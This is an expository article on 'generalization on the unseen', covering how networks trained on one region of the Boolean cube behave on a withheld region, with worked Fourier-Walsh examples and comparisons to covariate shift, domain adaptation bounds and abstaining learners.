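# Generalization on the unseen: a formal model of extrapolation outside the training region

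## Background: Boolean functions written as sums of monomials

Generalization on the unseen is a setting in machine learning theory in which a neural network trains on every input in one region of its input space and is then tested for error on a region left out of training entirely. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, motivate the setting with arithmetic and logic, where almost any combination of symbols is a valid input and a training set can easily miss whole classes of inputs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler version earlier, in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, where one input coordinate keeps a single value throughout training and varies freely at test time.

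Both papers restrict the inputs to strings of +1s and −1s, which lets them use a well-developed branch of mathematics that O'Donnell (2021) traces back to work by Walsh in 1923. Every function on such strings can be written exactly as a sum of simple products.

### The Boolean cube and its monomials

The Boolean cube is the set of all 2ᵈ inputs with d coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. For d = 2, its points are the four corners of a square, and for d = 3, they are the eight corners of an ordinary cube. A function on the cube assigns an output to each point. In many examples the output is also +1 or −1, but the theory has to allow any real number because a network trained on labels of +1 and −1 will still output numbers such as 0.93.

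A monomial is a product of distinct coordinates, such as x₂ or x₁x₃. No coordinate needs to appear twice, since the squares of +1 and −1 are both 1. The empty product, which equals 1, is also a monomial. Each coordinate is either in a monomial or not, so d coordinates yield 2ᵈ monomials, as many as there are possible inputs. A monomial equals +1 when an even number of its coordinates are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. Flipping any one of its coordinates therefore flips its sign.

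Every real-valued function on the cube equals a weighted sum of monomials, and there is only one choice of weights that works. This sum is the function's Fourier-Walsh expansion:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) x^S

Here S runs over all sets of coordinates, x^S is the product of the coordinates in S, and the number f̂(S) is the weight on that monomial. (Readers who go on to the textbooks should know that many of them call f̂(S) a Fourier coefficient and keep the word "weight" for its square.)

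Why should such a sum always exist? O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a direct construction. For each input, build a polynomial that equals 1 at that input and 0 at all the others. With three coordinates and the input (−1, +1, −1), that polynomial is

(1 − x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 − x₃)/2

because any coordinate with the wrong sign makes one of the factors zero. Multiply each of these polynomials by the function's output at its input, add up the results and expand the brackets. Only monomials remain. For uniqueness, O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, count dimensions. A function on the cube amounts to a list of 2ᵈ free numbers, one output per input. The 2ᵈ monomials are just enough to produce every such list, so none of them is redundant, and no function can have two different expansions.

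### Majority, worked by hand

Three voters each cast +1 or −1, and Maj outputs whichever value occurs more often. Its expansion is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

At the input (+1, +1, −1), for instance, the sum in brackets is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and half of that is +1, the correct value. The last term corrects the formula, which would otherwise give 3/2 for a unanimous vote and 1/2 for a split one.

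There is a quicker way to find the weights than expanding brackets. The weight on a monomial is the average, over all inputs in the cube, of the function's output times the monomial:

f̂(S) = average of f(x) · x^S

For majority that means eight products per weight. The table has the working for three of the eight monomials. It shortens +1 to + and −1 to −, so ++− is the input on which only voter 3 votes −1.

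| Input | Maj | Maj · x₁ | Maj · x₁x₂ | Maj · x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | + | + | + | + |
| ++− | + | + | + | − |
| +−+ | + | + | − | − |
| −++ | + | − | − | − |
| +−− | − | − | + | − |
| −+− | − | + | + | − |
| −−+ | − | + | − | − |
| −−− | − | + | − | + |
| **Sum** | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Dividing by 8 gives a weight of 1/2 on x₁, zero on x₁x₂ and −1/2 on x₁x₂x₃. The Maj column sums to zero, so the constant also has weight zero. By symmetry, x₂ and x₃ have the same weight as x₁, and the other pairs have the same weight as x₁x₂. When outputs are +1 and −1, a weight measures how often the function agrees with the monomial, minus how often it disagrees. The majority agrees with voter 1 on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the weight on x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2.

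The averaging formula works because the product of two distinct monomials averages to zero over the cube. When two monomials are multiplied, any coordinate they share squares to 1, which leaves the product of the coordinates that appear in only one of them. If the monomials differ, at least one coordinate remains, so the product equals +1 on half of the cube and −1 on the other half. If they are the same, the product is 1 everywhere, and its average is 1. Averaging f(x) · x^S over the cube therefore leaves only the coefficient of x^S. This depends on averaging over the whole cube. On the half where x₁ = +1, the monomial x₁ and the constant 1 are the same function, so their product averages to 1 instead of 0.

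Coordinates that a function ignores add no nonzero weights. For example, the majority function on three of twenty coordinates still has only four nonzero weights, even though the cube now has 1,048,576 monomials. Any monomial containing one of the other seventeen coordinates has weight zero, because its product with the function averages to zero over the cube.

### Mean squares and degree

The same cancellation gives Parseval's identity, which holds for every real-valued function on the cube:

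average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)²

Squaring the expansion and averaging it shows why. Each product of two different monomials contributes nothing, and each monomial times itself contributes its squared weight. For majority, the output is always +1 or −1, so the mean square is 1. Its four nonzero weights each have size 1/2, so their squares also sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1.

The identity is most useful when applied to a difference. If g approximates f, then f − g is also a function on the cube, with weights f̂(S) − ĝ(S), so the mean squared error of g over the cube is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. For example, if we approximate majority by (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2, only the weight on x₁x₂x₃ is wrong, by 1/2, so we know the mean squared error is 1/4 without checking all eight inputs.

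The degree of a monomial is the number of coordinates in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among the monomials that have nonzero weight. Constants have degree 0, a single vote x₁ has degree 1, and majority has degree 3. Degree alone is a coarse description, because it ignores how much of the function sits at each level. In majority the three single votes account for 3/4 of the total squared weight and the triple product for 1/4, the split that Abbe and colleagues give in the 2024 paper. (O'Donnell and Tan print 1/2 and 1/2 for the same example. That is a slip, since three weights of 1/2 have squares that sum to 3/4.)

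### Splitting a function on one coordinate

Much of what follows concerns a single coordinate xₖ, and there is a convenient way to isolate its role. Sort the monomials of f by whether they contain xₖ. Collect the ones without it into a function f₀. The rest all share the factor xₖ, so take that factor out and let f₁ stand for what remains. Then

f = f₀ + xₖ f₁

and neither f₀ nor f₁ involves xₖ.

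Both parts can also be described without monomials. Setting xₖ = +1 turns f into f₀ + f₁, and setting xₖ = −1 turns it into f₀ − f₁. So f₀ is the average of f's values at these two settings, with the other variables fixed, and f₁ is half their difference. O'Donnell states the decomposition in this form and calls f₁ the discrete derivative of f in the direction of xₖ.

For majority and voter 1,

f₀ = (x₂ + x₃)/2 and f₁ = (1 − x₂x₃)/2

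When voters 2 and 3 agree, f₁ is 0 and f₀ is their common vote, so voter 1 doesn't affect the output. When they disagree, f₀ is 0 and f₁ is 1, so the output is x₁. By Parseval's identity, each part has a mean square of 1/2, and the two add up to the mean square of majority. The mean square of f₁ is called the Boolean influence of coordinate 1.

The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues has a four-coordinate example in which one coordinate acts as a switch. The output is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1, and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. As a formula,

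f = (x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃x₄)/2

Splitting on x₂ gives f₀ = (1 − x₁)x₃x₄/2 and f₁ = (1 + x₁)x₃/2. The term f₁ is zero when x₁ = −1 because the output then depends only on x₃ and x₄.

What happens to the weights when a coordinate is stuck at one value? Rothvoss (2025), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, another set of lecture notes, works this out for any group of fixed coordinates. With only xₖ fixed, at +1, the rule is short: each monomial that contains xₖ merges with the monomial that has the same other coordinates, and their weights add. (At −1 they subtract.) In majority with x₁ = +1, the monomial x₁ merges into the constant, whose weight goes from 0 to 1/2, and x₁x₂x₃ merges into x₂x₃, whose weight goes from 0 to −1/2. The result is

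(1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

which equals +1 unless voters 2 and 3 both vote −1. Its degree is 2, one lower than that of majority.

### Training to zero error, and implicit bias

A neural network is also a function from inputs to real numbers, but its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which often far outnumber the training examples. Training starts from random parameter values and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which in this setting is usually the average squared difference between the network's output and the target's over the training inputs. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step opposite the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) writes each step as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient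 descent, the usual version in practice, estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Training to zero error means continuing until the network's output matches the target on every training input, or until the remaining difference is negligible.

A network with many parameters can usually reach zero error on its training set in many ways, and the resulting functions may disagree on other inputs. The loss is zero for all of these functions, so which one training finds depends on something else, called implicit bias or implicit regularization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines this as the preference over solutions that comes from the training algorithm, the starting point, the parameterization and the path of training, even with no explicit penalty in the loss.

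Different parameters can fit the same training data but give different outputs on an unseen input, and the starting point of gradient descent can affect which parameters it finds. For example, suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is the input (+1, +1) with label 1. Any parameters with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both parameters equally at every step, because the two input coordinates are equal, and it ends at (1/2, 1/2). On the unseen input (+1, −1), this solution outputs 0, whereas (1, 0) outputs +1 and (0, 1) outputs −1. Gradient descent started at (1, 0) would stay there, because those parameters already fit the training example.

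According to Vardi, training a linear regression in the limit of very small steps ends at the zero-error solution closest to the starting point. If training starts at the origin, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

The preference can change with the architecture even when the set of functions the network can compute stays the same. In his discussion of classification, Vardi describes diagonal networks, which are linear networks whose layers multiply each coordinate separately. They still compute only linear functions, but training tends to lead them to sparse solutions, which have few nonzero entries. The scale of the starting values also matters. If it is large and training stops at a fixed accuracy, the preference is again determined by the Euclidean norm. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to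 training in discrete steps for networks of more than two layers, where most earlier work had assumed infinitely small steps.

Most research on implicit bias tries to explain why networks do well on new examples from the same source as the training data. In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues instead study inputs from a region with no training examples. Fitting the data perfectly does not by itself constrain the network's outputs there, so those outputs depend on the implicit bias. Abbe and colleagues propose that this bias favors low-degree monomials.

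## The setup: what is withheld and how the error is measured

The setup grew out of a benchmark meant to separate memorization from reasoning. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) gave neural networks inputs in which one part, the pointer, determines where in the rest of the input the answer lies. In one version, four images of handwritten digits form a two-by-two grid, with the pointer at the top left. The label is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. In another version, the input is a row of eleven digits, and the first selects one of the other ten. In harder tasks, the pointer selects a window of neighboring digits, and the label is a function of those digits, such as their median or their sum modulo 10.

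A network that does well on this task may have learned the pointer rule, or it may just be matching each test input to similar training inputs. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept certain digits out of certain positions during training. For example, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared at the top right, though they did appear elsewhere in the grid. The test used only the missing combinations, and two standard image networks that had mastered the ordinary task fell to zero accuracy. When the researchers instead withheld a pattern from the window of a digit row, the networks that trained successfully got the withheld cases right.

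### From digits to one frozen bit

In 2022 Abbe and colleagues, a team of seven that included the benchmark's four creators, replaced its images with strings of bits but kept its logic. In the string 101 00100110, for example, the first three bits are the pointer, and a window of length two starts at each of the other eight. The pointer 101 is 5 in binary, and since counting starts at 000, it selects the sixth window, which starts at the sixth of those eight bits and contains 11. If the label is the parity of the window, it is 0, because 11 has an even number of 1s. The eighth window has only one bit left to cover, and the 2022 experiments mostly leave it short. The four-coordinate switch function in the background section is a smaller task of the same type, with a one-bit pointer and two overlapping windows.

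Abbe and colleagues also simplified what training leaves out by freezing a single bit outside the pointer at 1, which they called the canonical holdout. In the example, freezing the seventh of the eight further bits means that the sixth window shows only 01 or 11 during training. The first five windows still show all four patterns, so a learner that had learned that the same rule applies to every window could fill in the missing cases. For this reason, they believed that one frozen bit keeps the essence of the benchmark.

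But the argument depends on the pointer structure. If the target is a majority of three votes and voter 1 is frozen, no other part of the input shows how a −1 from voter 1 would affect the target. Frozen features also occur in more ordinary data. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, then receives a photo where that pixel is yellow.

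The 2022 paper left other kinds of holdout for future work. Abbe and colleagues studied them in a 2023 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They allowed any region to be missing from the training data and named the setting generalization on the unseen, or GOTU. They published the extended journal version in 2024.

They studied such an extreme case for two reasons. The first is that training sets for arithmetic and logic have gaps, because there are too many possible inputs to include them all. For example, there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit strings to add. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, call these gaps "holes" in the sampled domain. Their main example is length, because training inputs have some maximum length however densely one samples, and the model can always be tested on longer ones. The second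 reason is that memorization can't help, since a lookup table that is correct on every training input would have no entry for any test input.

### The definition, and what it idealizes

The definition starts with a domain, here the Boolean cube, and a target function f that gives every input a label. Choose a set U of inputs to withhold. This is the unseen region, and the rest of the cube is the seen region. Train the network on every input in the seen region, with correct labels, until its output g equals f on all of them. Any function that agrees with f on the whole seen region is an interpolator. Then draw test inputs uniformly from U and measure the squared error:

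unseen error = average over x in U of (g(x) − f(x))²

Each of these conditions removes a possible explanation for a wrong answer. The network was trained on every input outside U, so there is no sampling error from a small or unlucky training set. Zero training error shows that the network can represent the target on the seen region. Because the labels are correct, there is no noise to fit. Test inputs are drawn uniformly from U, which keeps the score from depending on which unseen inputs happen to be common.

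The remaining factor is the network's implicit bias, which determines which interpolator it learns. If two networks meet all these conditions but have different unseen errors on the same target, they must have learned different interpolators.

The drawback of this clean comparison is that the unseen error does not indicate how many examples a network needs. In real training sets, sparse sampling and missing regions usually occur together.

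Small experiments can come close to the ideal of training on every input in the seen region. The pointer task that Abbe and colleagues used in 2022 has eleven bits, so freezing one leaves 1,024 possible training inputs. Sixteen batches of 64 random inputs contain that many draws. There may be infinitely many real-valued inputs, so Pushkin and colleagues assume that the learner has access to the whole distribution over the seen region, which again makes the sampling error zero.

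### A few relevant coordinates among many

Withholding x₁ = x₂ = −1 from a cube with three coordinates removes just two inputs. Abbe and colleagues therefore also define a sparse version, in which the target depends on only P of the d coordinates, and d may be far larger than P. Only those P coordinates determine whether an input is withheld. The other d − P take all their values in both the seen and unseen regions.

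For example, suppose the function to be learned is the majority vote of three voters, who are three of the 40 coordinates of a cube, and we withhold every input on which voters 1 and 2 both vote −1. The cube has about 1.1 trillion inputs, and the unseen region contains a quarter of them, about 275 billion. If we draw a million training inputs at random from the seen region, the sample contains only about one in 825,000 of the inputs there, so almost all of the seen region is missing too. But each of the six permitted combinations of the three votes appears in the sample about 167,000 times, while the two withheld combinations never appear.

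Unseen data therefore differs from an unseen domain. A larger sample would fill in the missing inputs of the seen region, but no sample from that region, however large, would contain voters 1 and 2 both voting −1. The sparse version also makes the idealized training set less demanding, because a sample can include every permitted combination of the relevant coordinates many times without including every permitted input. The theory typically keeps P fixed and lets d grow. Abbe and colleagues later made this condition more prominent by limiting their main finding to "sparse functions" in the journal abstract, a qualification that the conference abstract lacks.

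### Four kinds of withheld region

Any set of inputs can serve as the unseen region, as long as some inputs are left to train on. The table shows four kinds of unseen region that appear in this work, each on a cube with three coordinates. The string −++ stands for the input (−1, +1, +1).

| Kind of region | Inputs withheld if | Unseen inputs | Share of cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen bit | x₁ = −1 | −++, −+−, −−+, −−− | 1/2 |
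| Forbidden pattern | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | −−+, −−− | 1/4 |
| Parity constraint | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | −++, +−+, ++−, −−− | 1/2 |
| More than r entries of −1, with r = 1 | two or three entries are −1 | −−+, −+−, +−−, −−− | 1/2 |

A frozen bit is easy to notice when checking the training data one coordinate at a time, because x₁ never changes. A forbidden pattern is harder to spot, because voters 1 and 2 each vote both ways during training and only the case where both vote −1 is missing. Pushkin and colleagues describe an arithmetic version in which the target is the product of two whole numbers. At least one of them is always 1 in training, so the learner never sees two numbers other than 1 multiplied together. If the numbers can only be +1 and −1, this is the forbidden pattern in the table.

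Under the parity constraint, the seen inputs are +++, +−−, −+− and −−+. Any two coordinates take all four combinations of values across these inputs, so checking every pair would not reveal the constraint. It can be detected only from all three coordinates together, because their product is always +1.

Limiting the number of −1s represents length on a cube where every input has the same number of coordinates. The idea comes from Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022). In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, they trained language models to report whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Someone reading such a string from left to right would change their running answer only at a 1, so the number of 1s is the number of steps that matter. They fixed the strings at 30 bits, trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Outside the training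 range, the models did no better than guessing.

In the version by Abbe and colleagues, −1 represents the bit 1, and training includes only inputs with at most r coordinates equal to −1. If the target is a majority of three and r = 1, every training label is +1. With 20 coordinates and r = 5, the seen region contains 21,700 of the cube's 1,048,576 inputs, or about 2%.

### Two ways to measure the error

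The unseen error is the convention in the 2023 and 2024 papers. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues released the frozen bit at test time and let it take both values equally often, so half of their test inputs came from the seen region. They also divided the mean squared error by two:

full-cube error = ½ · average over the whole cube of (g(x) − f(x))²

The factor of ½ makes their main formula, which relates this error to the Boolean influence, come out without a constant.

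To convert between the two, let p be the share of the cube that is unseen. An interpolator makes no errors on the seen region, so averaging over the whole cube multiplies its unseen error by p, and the ½ then halves the result:

full-cube error = (p/2) · unseen error

A frozen bit has p = 1/2, so the full-cube error is a quarter of the unseen error, as Abbe and colleagues note in their 2024 paper.

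For example, suppose a network is trained on the majority of three with voter 1 frozen at +1, and learns the frozen function (1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, which ignores voter 1. The unseen inputs are the four with x₁ = −1. The network is right on these inputs when voters 2 and 3 agree, but when they disagree it outputs +1 while the true majority is −1, for a squared error of 4. The squared errors are therefore 0, 4, 4 and 0, and the unseen error is their mean, 2. The mean squared error over all eight inputs is 1, and the full-cube error is half of that, 1/2.

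This network is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, and its full-cube error is also 1/2. With a frozen bit, the share of wrong unseen answers always equals the full-cube error if the target and the interpolator both output only +1 and −1. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so a network that is wrong on a share q of the unseen inputs has an unseen error of 4q and a full-cube error of q. Networks can also output numbers in between. For a target with values +1 and −1, a network that outputs 0 on every unseen input has an unseen error of 1 and a full-cube error of 1/4. A network that guesses +1 or −1 at random has twice those errors in expectation, 2 and 1/2.

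*Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) uses a third convention. It averages over the whole cube, as the 2022 convention does, but omits the factor of ½ and still calls the result the error on the unseen. In the majority example this error is 1, which is half the unseen error of 2 and twice the full-cube error.

The factor of four holds only when the unseen region is half the cube. For the forbidden pattern in the table, p is 1/4 and the factor is 8. The conversion also assumes zero training error. If some error remains on the seen region, it adds (1 − p)/2 times its mean square to the full-cube error but does not change the unseen error.

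## How this differs from covariate shift

Freezing a coordinate changes which inputs a network trains on but leaves the labeling rule alone. Statisticians call a change of this type covariate shift. The term goes back to Shimodaira's paper of 2000, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which had in mind cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the population as a whole. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), the definition reads

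p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x) and p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x)

where x is an input and y its label.

Freezing a coordinate fits the definition of covariate shift, because the input distribution changes between training and test while the same function f labels every input. In training, each input with xₖ = +1 has probability 2/2ᵈ and each input with xₖ = −1 has probability zero. If the test distribution is uniform over the whole cube, every input has probability 1/2ᵈ.

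But most of the useful theory of covariate shift assumes more than the definition. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes a common additional condition, that any set of inputs with positive probability at test time must also have positive probability in training. According to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), guarantees for covariate shift often rest on a condition of this kind. A frozen coordinate violates it on half of the cube. On that half, the assumption that the two labeling rules are equal is also only a stipulation, because no training example could confirm or contradict it.

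A distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) sort shifts into four cases by how the training and test supports overlap: the two match, the training support contains the test support, the test support contains the training support, or they overlap in part. When a coordinate is frozen in training and the test covers the whole cube, the test support contains the training support. If the test covers only the unseen half, the supports have no input in common, which is more extreme than any of the four cases.

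### Reweighting when one value is rare

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

so that an input twice as common at test time as in training counts double. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains, the weighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the expected test loss. The reason is a cancellation: averaging over training inputs multiplies each loss by p_train(x), the weight divides by it, and p_test(x) remains.

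Suppose that xₖ = −1 is rare in training but not absent. It occurs at rate ε, the other coordinates are uniform, and the test inputs are uniform over the whole cube. The weights are

w = 1/(2ε) if xₖ = −1

w = 1/(2(1 − ε)) if xₖ = +1

At ε = 0.01 these weights are 50 and about 0.505, so one rare example counts as much as 99 common ones. Half of the estimated loss depends on 1% of the examples, which makes the estimate noisy. A common measure of this noise is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a large sample, it is about 4ε(1 − ε) times the actual number of examples. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 training examples.

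| Rate ε of xₖ = −1 | Weight if xₖ = −1 | Weight if xₖ = +1 | Expected examples with xₖ = −1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.556 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.505 | 100 | 396 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5005 | 10 | 40 |

More data solves the problem in every row. At ε = 0.01, about 253,000 examples would restore an effective sample of 10,000.

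A network that can fit all of its training examples may not need the weights. Shimodaira's result that the density ratio is asymptotically the best weight applies to misspecified models, in which no available function is exactly right. Suppose the target function is the majority of three votes, the inputs contain only those three votes, and voter 1 votes −1 in 1% of the training examples. Among 10,000 examples, each of the four inputs with x₁ = −1 appears about 25 times, and the other four inputs appear more often. Any function that fits all the examples is therefore the majority function, whether or not the examples are weighted.

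### When the value never occurs

At ε = 0 the formula gives an infinite weight for xₖ = −1, but no training example has xₖ = −1, and all the others have weight 1/2. The weighted loss is therefore half the mean squared error on the seen region, which is zero for every interpolator. The interpolators include the target f, the frozen function and the product xₖf, which for a ±1-valued f gives the opposite answer on every unseen input.

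The mean squared error over the cube is half the error on the seen region plus half the error on the unseen region, and the weighted loss contains only the first term. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that importance weighting gives the exact test risk if the training support covers the test support, and underestimates it otherwise. Their proof assumes a loss that is always positive, such as cross-entropy. With squared loss, which can be zero, the shortfall is half the unseen error, so it disappears only for a function that is right on every unseen input. If the test covers only the unseen region, every training example gets weight zero, and the weighted loss is zero for any function.

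This can't be detected from the effective sample size. It falls toward zero as ε falls, but at ε = 0 all the weights in the sample are equal, so the formula gives the full 10,000. The average weight is a better check. It should be about 1, but here it is 1/2 because half of the test probability lies where there are no training examples. A small positive ε can also produce a sample with no case of xₖ = −1 by chance. At ε = 0.0001, this happens in about 37% of samples of 10,000 examples, but drawing more examples would eventually produce some.

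Fang and colleagues illustrate the failure with points spread over a grid of four squares. The training data come from the two squares on the left, the test data come from all four, and the learner also has one labeled validation point in each square. Importance weighting worked well in one version of the task and failed completely in another, while their own method worked in both. Their method uses the validation points that resemble the training data to estimate weights, and adds the other validation points directly to the training loss. It therefore relies on labels from outside the training support, which are not allowed in generalization on the unseen.

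### A bound that is the same for every target

Domain adaptation is the study of learners that train on one distribution and must perform on another. Its best-known guarantee, from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, doesn't use density ratios, so it still applies when a coordinate is frozen. With both input distributions known exactly, it takes the form

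test error ≤ training error + ½ · divergence + λ

The errors are probabilities of a wrong answer, and the bound holds for every classifier in a chosen class. Two classifiers from the class may disagree more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other. The divergence is twice the largest gap between their training and test disagreement rates, over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any one classifier in the class achieves. It allows for labeling rules that differ between the two distributions, a difference that covariate shift rules out.

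Ben-David and colleagues do not consider frozen coordinates, but the substitution is short. Let the class contain every function from the cube to ±1, as a rough stand-in for a network that can fit anything. The target is in the class, so λ is zero, and an interpolator has zero training error. For the divergence, take two functions that disagree on the whole seen region and agree everywhere else. They disagree on all of the training inputs and on half of the test inputs. No pair has a larger gap than this 1/2, so the divergence is 1, and the bound is

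test error ≤ 1/2

over the whole cube. It can't be improved for this class, because xₖf is an interpolator and is wrong on exactly half of the cube.

The bound is 1/2 for every target, although the actual error depends on the target. Suppose coordinate 1 is frozen and the network learns the frozen function. The network then makes no errors if the target is x₂, but it is wrong on 1/4 of the cube if the target is the majority of three, and on 1/2 if the target is x₁. (For ±1 outputs, the full-cube error is twice these figures.) The bound is attained for x₁ but is too loose to be useful for the other two targets. When the test covers only the unseen region, the divergence rises to 2 and the bound to 1, which every classifier satisfies.

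The bound is more informative if the class contains only functions that ignore x₁. The training and test distributions differ only in x₁, so any two such functions disagree equally often under both, and the divergence is zero. For the majority target, λ is now 1/4, which the frozen function achieves with no training error and a test error of 1/4. The bound is then exact, and the same calculation shows that λ is always half the Boolean influence of the frozen coordinate. But the training data don't determine λ or justify restricting the class this way. Justifying the restriction would require a separate reason to think that trained networks ignore a coordinate that never varied in training.

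### Why unlabeled test inputs do not help

Learners in domain adaptation usually receive a sample of unlabeled test inputs. Ben-David and colleagues use such a sample to estimate the divergence by training a classifier to separate training inputs from test inputs. When the coordinate xₖ is frozen, a classifier that uses only xₖ correctly identifies half of the test inputs and misclassifies no training inputs, which gives the divergence of 1 found above. A learner can therefore use unlabeled inputs to detect that something has changed, and even which coordinate it is, but not to learn how the target behaves when that coordinate changes.

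Ben-David and colleagues prove this in their impossibility paper. They construct training and test distributions with disjoint supports and two labeling rules that agree on the training support and give opposite labels on the test support. The learner receives the same labeled examples and the same unlabeled test inputs under either rule, so it cannot tell which rule is correct. Whatever classifier it outputs, its test error rates under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Majority and x₁ · majority are such a pair when x₁ is frozen at +1 in training and the test inputs come from the unseen half.

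Each unseen input differs from some seen input in only one coordinate, but another example in the same paper shows that such closeness isn't enough for generalization. The training points are at odd multiples of a small number ξ on a line, all labeled 0, and the test points are at even multiples, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. Every test point is right next to a training point, yet the classifier that does best in training is wrong on nearly all of the test points.

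*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) concludes that guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge or a prohibitively large training sample. When a coordinate is frozen, even a larger sample doesn't help, because in generalization on the unseen the learner already has every input in the seen region. Abbe and colleagues distinguish their 2022 setup from domain adaptation because their learner has no data from the test distribution, not even unlabeled inputs. On a known cube, this puts the learner at little disadvantage, since anyone who knows which region is missing can list its inputs.

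### Off-training-set error

David Wolpert's off-training-set error is also an average over only the inputs that are absent from the training sample. Wolpert used it in the "no free lunch" theorems, which compare learning algorithms averaged over all possible targets. His set of test inputs depends on the sample and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an unseen region is fixed before sampling, and no training data comes from it however large the sample is.

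In the eleven-bit pointer task with one bit frozen, if the network has trained on 512 of the 1,024 seen inputs and gets the other 512 right, its off-training-set error is two-thirds of its unseen error. This is because 1,024 of the 1,536 inputs outside the training set have the frozen bit flipped. Once the network has trained on all 1,024 seen inputs, the two measures are equal if both weight the remaining inputs equally. Without a frozen bit, training on the whole cube would leave no off-training-set inputs to test.

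### Learners that may decline to answer

The impossibility arguments apply only when the learner must answer on every test input. Goldwasser and colleagues drop this requirement in a model called PQ learning, named for the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and rejects everything outside that set. The share of P that it rejects must be small, and so must the share of Q that it accepts but misclassifies.

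The model sets no fixed limit on how much of the test distribution the learner may reject. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this share is at most the rejection rate in training plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same set. When one coordinate is frozen in training and the test covers the whole cube, that distance is 1/2.

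Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the allowed class for a rival that matches h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until no strong rival is left. How it would treat a frozen coordinate depends on the class:

- If every function on the cube is allowed, one rival agrees with h on the seen region and contradicts it on the whole unseen region. Rejectron therefore rejects all of the unseen inputs in its first round.
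- If the class contains only majorities of three coordinates, and the target is such a majority with one voter frozen, the seen region leaves just one candidate. Rejectron finds no rival, accepts every input and makes no errors.

The data in the two cases can be identical, with only the learner's prior information about the target differing. Goldwasser and colleagues also used handwritten letters to test a variant that ignores the labels. The training set contained only lowercase letters, while the test set contained both lowercase and uppercase. The variant achieved high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were uppercase.

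Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead charge a fixed price α for each abstention, where a wrong answer costs 1. They call inputs that occur at test time but have zero probability in training "blind spots". For n training examples, n unlabeled test inputs and a class of complexity v (its VC dimension), their bound is

expected loss ≤ α · Dₖ + 2vk · log₂(3n)/n

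for any number k ≥ 1, which here has nothing to do with the index of the frozen coordinate. Dₖ adds up, over all inputs, the amount by which p_test(x) exceeds k times p_train(x). This bound expresses the difference between a rare value and an absent one in a single formula. If the value −1 occurs at rate 0.01 in training, setting k = 50 makes Dₖ zero. The remaining term is 50 times as large as it would be at k = 1, but it still goes to zero as n grows. If the value never occurs, Dₖ is 1/2 for every k. The bound then never falls below α/2, however much data the learner has.

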